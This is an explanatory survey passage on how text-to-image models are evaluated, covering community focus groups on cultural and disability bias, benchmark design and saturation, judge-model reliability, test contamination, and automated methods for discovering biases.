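### Complaints on Reddit

In an early-stage study, *Characterizing the Flaws of Image-Based AI-Generated Content*, Vasir and Huh-Yoo (2025) analysed 482 Reddit posts about flaws that users of AI tools had come across. They found four themes: logical fallacy, AI surrealism, misinformation and cultural bias. They compared these themes with an existing framework for errors in AI-generated text to find flaws unique to images.

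The collection includes only posts about flaws, so it can't show what share of pictures are flawed. It probably also underreports stereotypes, because people are more likely to post a bizarre picture than one of a male engineer, which looks fine until someone compares many pictures. Even so, cultural bias emerged as a theme.

### Ten artists and one model

De Groote and Riccio presented *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* at the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity. For the study, they watched six women and four men make pictures. The participants were of seven nationalities and worked in fields such as film, design and games.

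Each artist first described a person or scene they expected a model to misrepresent, the picture they hoped for, and the stereotype they feared. They then tried to make the picture with Stable Diffusion 3 while thinking aloud, and gave an interview afterwards. They could generate up to ten pictures. The website started each one from scratch, so they could correct a picture only by changing the prompt.

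One artist asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got anime. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" gave a realistic picture, although the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist asked for a gay man and kept getting muscular, bare-chested men. Adding "fully clothed" didn't help until he also set the scene in the mountains in winter.

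Some corrections seemed to introduce a new stereotype, which de Groote and Riccio call a secondary bias. An artist asked for a café owner who looked tired after a long shift. When she specified a blonde woman, the owner smiled and posed anyway, but when she specified a Gambian or Latin American woman, the owner looked serious and absorbed in her work. This may be a real pattern, but three pictures are weak evidence. If the model drew a smile half the time whatever the woman's origin, the same pattern would appear by chance one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), and the ten-picture limit left room for only a few more pictures.

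Several artists wrote instructions such as "no glasses" or "no white person", which their model often failed to follow. The model may handle "no" badly rather than have strong stereotypes, since the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 almost always failed such instructions in the MMMG benchmark.

An artist who wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure avoided the word "prophet" for fear of a caricature, and instead described a man in the desert holding a camel's reins. One picture showed the camel's head in the man's hands. The artist saw a possible reference to the battle of Karbala, where the Prophet Muhammad's grandson Husayn was killed and beheaded. A catalogue of anatomical errors would list only a displaced body part. Audits also miss caution like his, because auditors can't examine pictures that people decide not to request.

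The artists chose subjects they expected the model to get wrong, so the failure rate they found is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. All ten also used the same model on the same website.

### People looking at pictures of their own communities

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, ran focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed what makes a portrayal of their culture good or bad. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120 and used to generate pictures with four models. In the second session, each participant reviewed pictures from four or five prompts.

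*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that models repeatedly produced the same few reductive images of each disability. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of work with organisations for people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. The table lists some of the errors these studies identified.

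| Subject | What the picture showed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi Language Day | Hindi text | The day honours the Bengali language |
| Bangladesh Liberation War | Men in turbans | They looked like Indian soldiers |
| Heer Ranjha, a love story from rural Punjab | A man dressed like a monarch | Ranjha comes from a farming family, and Heer is missing |
| A Dalit family celebrating Diwali (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) | An upper-caste celebration | Dalit celebrations have their own features |
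| A blind person with a white cane | The cane held in the armpit | Users hold it in the hand |
| A person of short stature at a blackboard | A stool with one step, and a woman who looked like a child in uniform | The stools that people use have a second step, and the woman should look like an adult |

Labelling software could find a festival, a cane or a stool in these pictures and miss every error. Thieme and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures scored well on common automatic measures despite showing a Braille display, an electronic device with moving pins, as a sheet of paper. They also cite a study in which people from outside a region preferred exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it to realistic ones. Adding human labellers who don't know the subject therefore doesn't solve the problem.

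Some participants blamed the training data. One Indian participant mentioned the "empirical abundance of certain kinds of images" of India. Training data could also explain the Hindi text generated for Bangladeshi Language Day, since it may include far more Hindi than Bengali. But the model might also be unable to draw Bengali letters, or its text encoder might barely distinguish India from Bangladesh. Qadri and colleagues say they didn't separate the effects of different words in the prompts and can't explain why particular images appeared.

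### Who takes part, and who disagrees

Qadri and colleagues' participants may not have mentioned every error that was present. The study had 36 participants, but if the researchers spread the 120 prompts evenly, only one or two people reviewed each. If one in 20 members of a community would notice a certain error, a group of 36 has an 84% chance of including at least one person who would notice it (1 − 0.95³⁶), but a group of two has only a 10% chance.

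The problems people report depend partly on who they are. In the South Asian study, a Dalit academic described in detail how pictures of Dalit life showed only dirt and hardship, while participants from other castes didn't raise the point. Bangladeshis and Pakistanis objected more forcefully than Indians did to the Indian look of pictures of "South Asia". All participants spoke English and 17 were academic researchers, so Qadri and colleagues suspect that their sample leaned towards the urban upper class.

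Organisations that speak for a community have similar gaps in whom they consult. The Kenyan group for people with vision impairments held a workshop with 16 members, all from Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but they also worried about excluding rural members. The project's leader later visited rural areas, met many blind farmers and added farming to the list of subjects the community wanted shown.

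People can also disagree about a picture even when they agree on what it shows. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants generated pictures with Google's Gemini. One picture showed children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa. A British participant thought the children looked "very regimented" and was reminded of pictures that aid organisations have long distributed. A test that recorded only the majority view would hide this disagreement.

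Not everyone wants a more flattering picture. The representative of the American dwarfism organisation said she would feel validated if some pictures still showed strangers staring, because that is part of her community's experience, though an auditor might count the same pictures as demeaning.

### From a report to a test

Testing a user's report requires restating it as a claim about many pictures. In the café owner example, a tester could keep the rest of the prompt fixed, change only the woman's description, and generate 40 pictures for each description with different seeds. People who hadn't seen the prompts would record whether she was smiling. If 80% of the blonde women and 40% of the Gambian women smiled, the difference would be about four times its standard error, far too large to be chance. If the rates were similar, the pattern in the artist's pictures was probably a coincidence.

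*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) repeated part of Mack's study with prompts of the form "a person with …", completed with conditions such as hearing loss, cerebral palsy or bipolar disorder. For "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the pictures contained a wheelchair, although most disabled people don't use one. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which four popular models also drew disabled people disproportionately often as wheelchair users, and as elderly and sad. Together, these results show that the focus groups had noticed a common pattern.

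Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, turned the same focus groups' complaints into rules for labelling. The original study had identified 17 stereotypes. Some, such as too many wheelchairs, are visible only across a set of pictures. The team sorted those that a single picture can show into four groups:

- images that invite pity, such as a sad, lonely or idle person
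- extreme images, such as superheroes or horror scenes
- images centred on medicine or death
- faulty equipment, such as a wheelchair with too many wheels, or a picture that focuses on the equipment instead of the person

They then had an AI model write prompts that named only a disability ("a person who is blind") or added an action or a place ("a Deaf person at the library"). After three rounds of refining the rules, two coders reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of between 0.74 and 0.79 for three of the groups. For medicine and death, kappa was only 0.37, although the coders agreed on 90% of the pictures. Pictures with medical or death-related content were probably rare, so most of that agreement was on pictures that plainly had neither.

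The wording of a prompt can determine what it tests. Qadri and colleagues changed "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore" because a model might misinterpret the original and produce a picture of daylight, which would reveal nothing about how the model depicts Lahore.

Communities can also supply prompts for things they want to see. Thieme and colleagues asked each organisation to collect about 400 photographs and explain why each was a good portrayal, then used the language model GPT-4o to turn the photographs and explanations into prompts. The prompts included subjects an outsider might not think of, such as a blind shop owner arranging her shelves so she can remember where everything is. However, GPT-4o may have introduced assumptions, so community members should check the prompts. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) favour letting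 participants write their own prompts, which brings the test closer to everyday use.

As a precaution, Kiden and colleagues have evaluators write down what a picture should and shouldn't include before they generate any, which makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards. The evaluators then generate at least three pictures per model from a fixed template and discuss them with other members of the same culture. Three pictures are enough for a discussion, but too few to measure how often an error occurs. An error that occurs in 20% of pictures has only a 49% chance of appearing in a set of three (1 − 0.8³).

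### Automating a community's judgement

Community members can't review every new picture, so researchers have tried to build software that judges pictures as they would. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* describes a judge model that applies criteria researchers wrote from interviews with community members. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses ratings instead. The leaders of the three organisations in Thieme and colleagues' work each rated up to 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate judge model, a "Community Scorer", on each leader's ratings.

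They then tested the scorers on pictures from 40 new prompts per community. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the leader's, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order).

| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
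| LLaVAScore, a judge model's rating of the same thing | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The scorer's underlying model before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore was almost useless for this purpose, so a developer who relied on it could improve a model's score without making its images more acceptable to these communities. The Community Scorers did best. Their lead over the untrained model was statistically significant, but their lead over LLaVAScore was not after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

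Each scorer was trained and tested on ratings from the same leader. The leaders had consulted their members beforehand, but the results don't show whether other members would agree with the ratings. When the leader of the vision-impairment organisation rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54). The researchers also removed pictures with deformed bodies so that the leaders wouldn't have to see them, and they warn that the scorers may be unreliable on such pictures.

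## Tests with fixed sets of prompts

Researchers compare many models, or successive versions of one model, by giving them the same list of prompts and scoring the pictures by the same rules. These tests, also called benchmarks, mostly measure whether each picture matches its prompt.

### From prompt to score

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, use the prompt "six oval stones" to explain a common flaw in scoring. A fixed test usually handles such a prompt in four steps:

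1. The model draws one or more pictures.
2. A language model or a template turns the prompt into questions, such as "How many stones are there?" and "What shape are they?"
3. A person or a judge model answers the questions by looking at the picture.
4. A program or a language model compares the answers with the prompt.

*TIFA* (2023) applied this method to 4,000 prompts with 25,000 ready-made questions.

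Number and shape need separate scores. Suppose a prompt asks for six oval stones, and one model draws the right number in 20% of its pictures and the right shape in 60%, while another does the reverse. If the two kinds of error are independent, both models draw six oval stones 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). A single pass-or-fail score per picture would rate them equally, although one is worse at counting and the other at shapes. Their errors may also have different causes, such as captions that leave out numbers for the first model and a shortage of oval stones in the training pictures for the second.

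Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt. A model that gets 30% of its pictures right would pass such a test 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

### Twenty-seven kinds of failure

Hayes and colleagues sorted users' complaints into 11 broad kinds of failure and then into 27 narrower ones. For each, they wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke that failure. Five open models generated one picture per prompt, and people labelled each picture as a success or a failure. The table shows the success rates for some of the 27 categories.

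| Category | Flux | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Short text | 64% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 0% |
| Spatial relations | 50% | 23% | 17% | 23% | 10% |
| Leaving something out | 25% | 46% | 46% | 18% | 46% |
| Reversed relations ("a unicorn riding a man") | 7% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Counting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
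| Long text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 27 | 51% | 40% | 31% | 24% | 21% |

Flux had the best average and SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) the worst, but SDXL was better than Flux at leaving things out. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of failing all 30 prompts (0.9³⁰), so the scores of zero rule out success rates much above 10% but not occasional successes.

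In another test, Hayes and colleagues varied the length of the text that the picture had to contain. The five models' average success rate fell from 52% for three tokens (words or parts of words) to 14% for ten and zero for fifty.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human labellers. Their judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, which relies on a judge model's answer to one question about the whole prompt. Both figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. People rejected about two-thirds of all the pictures, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 67% of the time. The comparison with VQAScore may have had a different baseline, because Hayes and colleagues describe limiting it to prompts that some models got right and others wrong. Across 750 prompts per image model, the three judge models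 they tried were right 74% to 77% of the time, slightly better than rejecting everything.

### How GenEval stopped working

GenEval, released in 2023, became a standard test of basic abilities. Its 553 prompts cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours, positions, and counts from two to four. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program works out their positions from the detector's bounding boxes.

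SDXL scores zero on FineGRAIN's counting prompts but does better on GenEval. According to *DraCo* (2025), it scores 39% on GenEval's counting prompts and 98% on its single-object prompts. FineGRAIN's counting prompts can require two red apples and three yellow bananas in the same image, so a score of zero doesn't mean that SDXL can never draw two apples.

GenEval is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by having three people judge each picture from eight models. By their judgments, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% of the prompts right when a language model had first expanded them, but GenEval's software gave it only 82.1%. With the original prompts, the software's score was 17.7 points lower than the human one. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the two scores differed by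 only about two points.

The training data of GenEval's detector helps explain this drift. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually have people or chairs around them. When a newer model drew a dining table without people or chairs, the detector labelled it a bench. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, much less than the error in GenEval's scores for recent models.

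T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, has about 6,000 prompts on attributes, relations and more complex scenes, and an extended version covers counting. It relies on the same kinds of specialised judge as GenEval, so its scores may have drifted too, though Kamath and colleagues did not check this. They found that some of its prompts written by a language model are too vague to score, such as one that describes the flavours of an aged wine.

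GenEval 2, a replacement for GenEval, has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and relations. By human judgement, the best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the complete pictures. Most of this gap arises because a picture is correct only if every element is right. If each element independently came out right 85.3% of the time, a picture with *n* elements would be fully correct with probability 0.853ⁿ, which averages 38% over the test's prompt lengths. A model can therefore score low on long prompts even if no single element is very difficult, although counting, positions and actions such as chasing caused the most errors.

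### Open-ended tasks

Users rarely ask for odd combinations of objects in exact numbers. *ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,600 tasks closer to everyday use, such as posters, diagrams and game screens. The tasks cover six subjects, from artworks to screenshots, and fall into six types. One type is generating an image from text alone, and the other five involve editing an image or using images as references.

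Three people rated each result for relevance to the prompt, appearance, coherence and visual flaws. They also marked missing or distorted objects and the regions that had lowered their ratings. This catches errors that a checklist based on the prompt would miss, such as a chart titled "growth" whose values fall.

Models did well on art and photographs, and badly on screenshots and information graphics. GPT-Image-1 was the best overall. Qwen-Image was an exception among the open models, leading on pictures that consist mainly of text. Its developers had made synthetic training pictures of this kind, and Sani and colleagues suggest that such data could help other models. That is plausible, but Qwen-Image also differs from the others in design and size, which may also explain its lead. Training the same model with and without the synthetic pictures would be a fair test.

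### What the newest systems get wrong

New tests can saturate within a year. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) cite GenExam, a 2025 set of exam-style drawing tasks on which GPT-Image-2 already scores 74.6%. Their own test, from October 2026, has 801 much harder tasks, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, a tree trunk with exactly 47 rings, or twelve rhyming lines that each end in "-ation". A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

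| Model | Written text | Quantity and precision | Requests that contradict common sense | World knowledge | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 6.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4% | 40.8% | 38.4% | 27.5% | 40.5% |

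The scores are low partly because Hu and colleagues kept only tasks on which five other models did badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary prompts. The models can still be compared, and the table shows a large improvement from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5. OpenAI has since released a newer version and published a *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* for it.

Many of the failures probably don't come from a lack of suitable training pictures. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require a calculation, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could draw many of these pictures once the language model had worked out what they should contain.

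**Counting.** Human scores on GenEval show that the best systems no longer have serious trouble drawing two to four objects. Larger numbers and crowded scenes are still a serious problem, as the Visual Generative Lab's test with plain circles showed for open models.

**Text.** Short English phrases have also become much easier for models to write, but they still often fail at long passages with strict requirements. There is much less evidence for non-Latin scripts. Yao and colleagues included 20 prompts for Chinese text in MMMG, so one picture changes a model's score by five points. Good results in English or Chinese don't show that a model can write Bengali, which the picture of Bangladeshi Language Day required.

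**Clocks.** Advertisements nearly always show watches at ten past ten. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures, and in 19% under a stricter tolerance. The two GPT 2.5 models were right every time, and Seedream 5 Pro and Nano Banana 2.1 came close. Two FLUX.2 models and MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial.

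Older open models do even worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks these models drew had both hands within 6° of the right position. All of the requested times were on the quarter-hour, so a model that always drew 10:10 would have scored zero.

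Cazzaniga also attached a simple drawing of the three dials to the prompt, which raised the share of fully correct pictures to 75%. MAI Image 2.5 went from none to nine out of nine, so it could draw other times even though the written prompt alone didn't get it to. Similarly, in the experiments with coloured shapes, steering revealed abilities that prompting could not. The result doesn't show that the model understood the times, since the drawing supplied the answer. Cazzaniga did not examine any training data, so the result also doesn't prove that advertisements caused the default.

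Models used to leave a wine glass about half full even when users asked for wine up to the brim, supposedly because photographs show glasses that way. A press test from March 2025, reposted as *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025), suggests that ChatGPT's then-new image generator could fill the glass. One good picture is weak evidence that the failure has gone, because it doesn't show how often the generator succeeds or whether other systems do.

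**Negation.** *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" in 11 open model configurations. The cup still had to appear, so a model couldn't pass by drawing nothing. Negation lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 31.3% for colours but barely changed it for distances, such as "near" and "not near". In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

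### Prompts that leak into training

Once researchers publish a test, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A developer can also train a model on thousands of pictures that imitate the test, either deliberately or by copying a popular dataset. The model's score then rises without an equal gain on other prompts. Elfatairy and colleagues list contamination from prompt templates among the known problems of detector-based tests. Outsiders who lack access to the training data can rarely prove contamination.

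The press test of the wine glass offers two explanations for the improvement. The new model may have extrapolated from ordinary glasses, or OpenAI may have added pictures of full ones to the training data. Adding pictures would be a legitimate repair, but the improvement would then be weak evidence that the model can draw other rarely photographed states. Testers could distinguish the two by asking for other vessels filled to the brim, such as a teacup or a test tube.

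Yao and colleagues paraphrased all of their prompts to make memorising harder. This helps if a model has learned particular wordings, but not if it was trained on many pictures of the same tasks. Drawing new prompts from an old template has a similar weakness. GenEval 2's vocabulary of 40 objects, 18 attributes and six numbers gives 4,320 combinations for prompts with a single kind of object, but a developer can generate training pictures for all of them.

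A stronger safeguard is to keep some prompts private, with different objects and wording but the same difficulty. If a model scored 95% on the public prompts and 70% on the private ones, while older models scored about the same on both, leakage would be a likely explanation.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Judge models also learn from web pictures, so they can have the same biases as the models they judge. Hayes and colleagues found that judge models often missed distorted bodies and sometimes explained them as optical illusions. Showing a judge model the original prompt made it more likely to rate the picture as correct.

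Testers can reduce this problem by asking for evidence before a verdict. In GenOlympiad, software draws a box around each object, a judge model checks the boxes, and a program counts them. On 117 difficult questions, this method's verdicts matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the judge answered directly. However, Hu and colleagues exclude a task when the software can't locate the evidence, which happens more often with weaker models. If many of the excluded pictures were failures, those models' scores are too high.

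The wording of the questions also matters. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight judge models with human labels on 600 pictures. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.74 when it answered a separate question about each requirement, but 0.48 when it answered one question about the whole prompt. Asking "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" reduced kappa for every judge, by as much as 0.19. Their detector-based method reached 0.72 and doesn't depend on wording, but they had tuned it on 140 of the labelled pictures. GenEval's history also suggests that the detectors will need replacing as image models change.

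As a further precaution, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a second judge from a different developer. This helps when a model was trained to score well with the first judge. But two judges can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they were trained on similar pictures. Even skilled judges can disagree on precise details. Güzelant and colleagues' own clock-drawing method scored between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

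Some tests leave out tasks that the judge can't check. Yao and colleagues left out groups of more than ten objects after finding that GPT-4o often miscounted them. This makes the scores more reliable, but the test can't detect errors in those larger groups.

Automated judges are better at ranking models than at explaining the models' mistakes. In ImagenWorld, the best judge agreed with people's rankings about as closely as people agreed with one another, but it couldn't reliably identify the faulty objects and regions.

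### Tests that vary rarity

To link failures to the training data, a test has to compare rare requests with common ones that are otherwise equally difficult. Most don't.

| Test | How it treats rarity |
|---|---|
| GenEval | Uses common objects |
| GenEval 2 | Combines objects and attributes at random, without counting how often they occur together |
| FineGRAIN | Includes unusual relations, but not in matched pairs with usual ones |
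| ImagenWorld | Varies the subject and the task |
| GenOlympiad | Selects tasks for difficulty |
| RareBench | Uses only unusual requests |
| NICE | Uses niche combinations and recent entities |
| "Let It Wag!" | Selects rare concepts by their counts in training data |

RareBench mainly tests rare combinations of familiar things, such as a dolphin with thorns, an example from *RADIANCE* (2026). It has 320 prompts in eight categories, according to *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026). Researchers sometimes use it alongside tests of common things, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) does with GenEval and T2I-CompBench. Using both kinds of test shows whether a method helps with both rare and common prompts, but it can't measure the effect of rarity because the prompts also differ in length, wording and complexity.

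A better test would use matched sets of four prompts, such as a plain dog, a dog with thorns, a plain cactus and a cactus with thorns. If the model can draw everything but the thorny dog, the combination is the problem. Its rarity in the training data would still be only one possible reason, since thorns may be harder to draw on fur. With counts from the training data, a tester could check across many such sets whether the model does better on more common combinations.

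Without such counts, a commercial system's poor score on rare animals or instruments doesn't establish a gap in its training data. Testers can get around this by requesting things that did not exist when the developer collected the data. *World-To-Image* (2025) introduced NICE, a prompt set that includes people, objects and events from after 2024. An older model can't have seen them in training, but a newer system may look them up before drawing, so testers would need to turn search off.

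## Tests that search for errors nobody has listed

A fixed test can find only the errors its makers thought to include. Hayes and colleagues tag each FineGRAIN prompt with exactly one of their 27 kinds of failure, so a model could draw the same brand of laptop on every desk without lowering its score. Audits that label only gender and race would also miss this error.

A longer list helps only a little because there are so many possible prompts. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 758 ordinary things and 437 attributes. Combining each thing with up to two attributes gives about 7.4 million prompts, whereas GenEval has 553. Researchers have therefore built tests that choose the properties or the prompts automatically.

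### Asking a language model what might be skewed

*OpenBias* (2024) describes a method that starts from a collection of captions:

1. A language model reads the captions and proposes properties that might be skewed. For each property, it writes a question and a list of possible answers. It discards a property if the caption already specifies it.
2. The image model under test draws pictures from the captions. The original study used 100 captions per property and 10 pictures per caption.
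3. A judge model answers the question for every picture, and a program scores how uneven the answers are.

The score is

*1 + (Σ p_c · log p_c) / log K*

where *p_c* is the share of pictures with answer *c* and *K* is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if all answers are equally common and 1 if every picture gets the same answer.

For the caption "a nurse talking to a patient", the language model might propose the nurse's gender, with the answers "woman" and "man". If the judge labels the nurse a woman in 9 of 10 pictures, the score is 0.53. The language model might also propose the colour of the uniform, which few auditors would think of. For "a male nurse talking to a patient", it should discard gender and keep uniform colour.

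OpenBias found that Stable Diffusion's pictures were skewed in gender and race, and also in laptop brands and the colour of trains. People who looked at the same pictures agreed with the judge model about the direction of the skew in 67% of cases. The judge model did worst on race. A high skew score doesn't prove an error, because the formula uses equal shares as its baseline and real trains don't come in equal numbers of every colour.

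Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt instead of a collection. GPT-3 proposes the properties and then writes counterfactual prompts, which are versions of the original with one property specified. For "a nurse", these might include "a female nurse" and "a male nurse". The image model draws 48 pictures for each prompt, a judge model describes what they show, and a program measures how far two sets of descriptions overlap:

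*overlap = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)*

*w* and *w′* are the numbers of times the same word occurs in the two sets. Suppose that "a nurse" gives 36 women and 12 men, while the prompt for female nurses gives only women and the prompt for male nurses gives only men. Counting just the words for gender, the overlap is 36/60 = 0.6 with the female nurses and 12/84 = 0.14 with the male ones. The final score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the overlaps differ, and here it is 0.46. An even split would give equal overlaps and a score of 0.

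Chinchure and colleagues asked people which properties might be skewed for 100 prompts. People accepted 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the properties that people considered relevant, or 87% for common social biases such as gender and age. In a separate test on generated pictures, the scores correlated moderately (0.51) with people's ratings of bias.

The judge model gave wrong answers about 18% of the time. In a simulation, random errors at that rate changed the final score by 13%. Systematic errors, such as regularly labeling male nurses as women, could distort the score much more.

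Later studies have found gaps in the biases OpenBias proposes. On 200 prompts that *MineTheGap* (2025) had selected as biased, OpenBias proposed only 19 different properties. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", it identified the kind of animal and the material of the basket as candidates, then discarded both because the caption specifies them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31% for OpenBias and 92% for its own method. That comparison favours the newer method because it uses *AutoDebias*'s own benchmark, which includes details such as spiky hair that OpenBias wasn't designed to detect.

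A search can also produce the prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a language model to write readable prompts that bring out as much bias as possible. The study found undocumented biases in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a model that other researchers had already corrected for bias. A corrected model can look balanced on standard job prompts and still be skewed when a prompt adds context. The search needs access to the image model's internal activations, so outsiders can't run it on GPT Image or Nano Banana.

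### Changing one thing and looking for other changes

Counterfactual prompts can also show whether changing one property changes others that should have stayed the same. The tester changes a single detail in a prompt, generates a batch of pictures from each version, and lists every other property that differs between the batches.

Chinchure and colleagues did this with pharmacists, using prompts that didn't mention gender. Stable Diffusion produced a larger share of men when the prompt placed the pharmacist in Asia or Africa than when it gave no location, and a smaller share when it placed the pharmacist in Europe. The images of the café owner, who smiled when she was blonde but not when she was Gambian, show the same kind of pattern, though that one was found by hand.

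A change like this can be a false alarm. The share of men among pharmacists may really differ between continents, in which case the tester has to choose a baseline, as in an audit. The change may also be due to chance. With 48 pictures per prompt and a share near one half, two batches from the same prompt can easily differ by up to 20 percentage points. Testers should generate a second batch from the original prompt and check that the change is larger than the difference between those two batches. Chinchure and colleagues' user studies covered the proposed properties, the scores and the judge, but not these side effects, so there is no figure for how often people would confirm them.

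The method needs only 96 pictures for one pair of prompts, but that number grows with every detail a tester wants to vary. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem by estimating how strongly each word in a prompt influences a given bias.

### Comparing two outputs without a correct answer

Software testers have long had to test some programs whose correct output nobody knows. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how several outputs relate to each other. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies a text's sentiment. A tester may not know the right label for a review, but replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label. If it does, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

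Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, applied this idea to image models that can edit photographs. An early version of *New Job, New Gender?* calls their tool, BiasPainter, a "metamorphic testing framework". It checks relations such as

*gender(edited photograph) = gender(original photograph)*

for prompts that say nothing about gender, race or age. The inputs were 54 photographs, three for each combination of three racial groups, two genders and three age groups, and 228 prompts about jobs, objects, activities and personality traits. Ten people had rated candidate words for neutrality, and the team dropped those that seemed tied to gender, race or age. The algorithm has three steps:

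1. The model edits every photograph with every prompt, which makes 12,312 pictures.
2. Software estimates the person's gender and age before and after, and measures the average brightness of the skin as a stand-in for race.
3. A program averages the changes for each prompt. A man who becomes a woman counts as +1, a woman who becomes a man as −1, and no change as 0.

The test produces a ranked list of words that change people. For the nurse, the prompt is "a person who is a nurse". The scores were 1.0 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.89 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, 0.78 for Midjourney, 0.67 for the research model InstructPix2Pix, and 0.44 for DALL-E 2. Unlike OpenBias, this test doesn't require deciding what share of nurses should be women, because the original photograph determines the right answer.

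These scores can't be averages over all 54 photographs, although the published formula implies that they are. Half of the photographs show women, who can't raise the score, so such an average couldn't exceed 0.5. All the gender scores in the study's list of most biased words are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that Wang and colleagues averaged over nine photographs of one gender. If so, Stable Diffusion 2.1 turned all nine men into women, and DALL-E 2 turned four of nine. Four out of nine is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 79%, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

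The search found associations that few people would have listed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned men into women for the word "brave" as consistently as Stable Diffusion 2.1 did for "nurse". The search also found familiar associations, such as Stable Diffusion XL turning women into men for "CEO".

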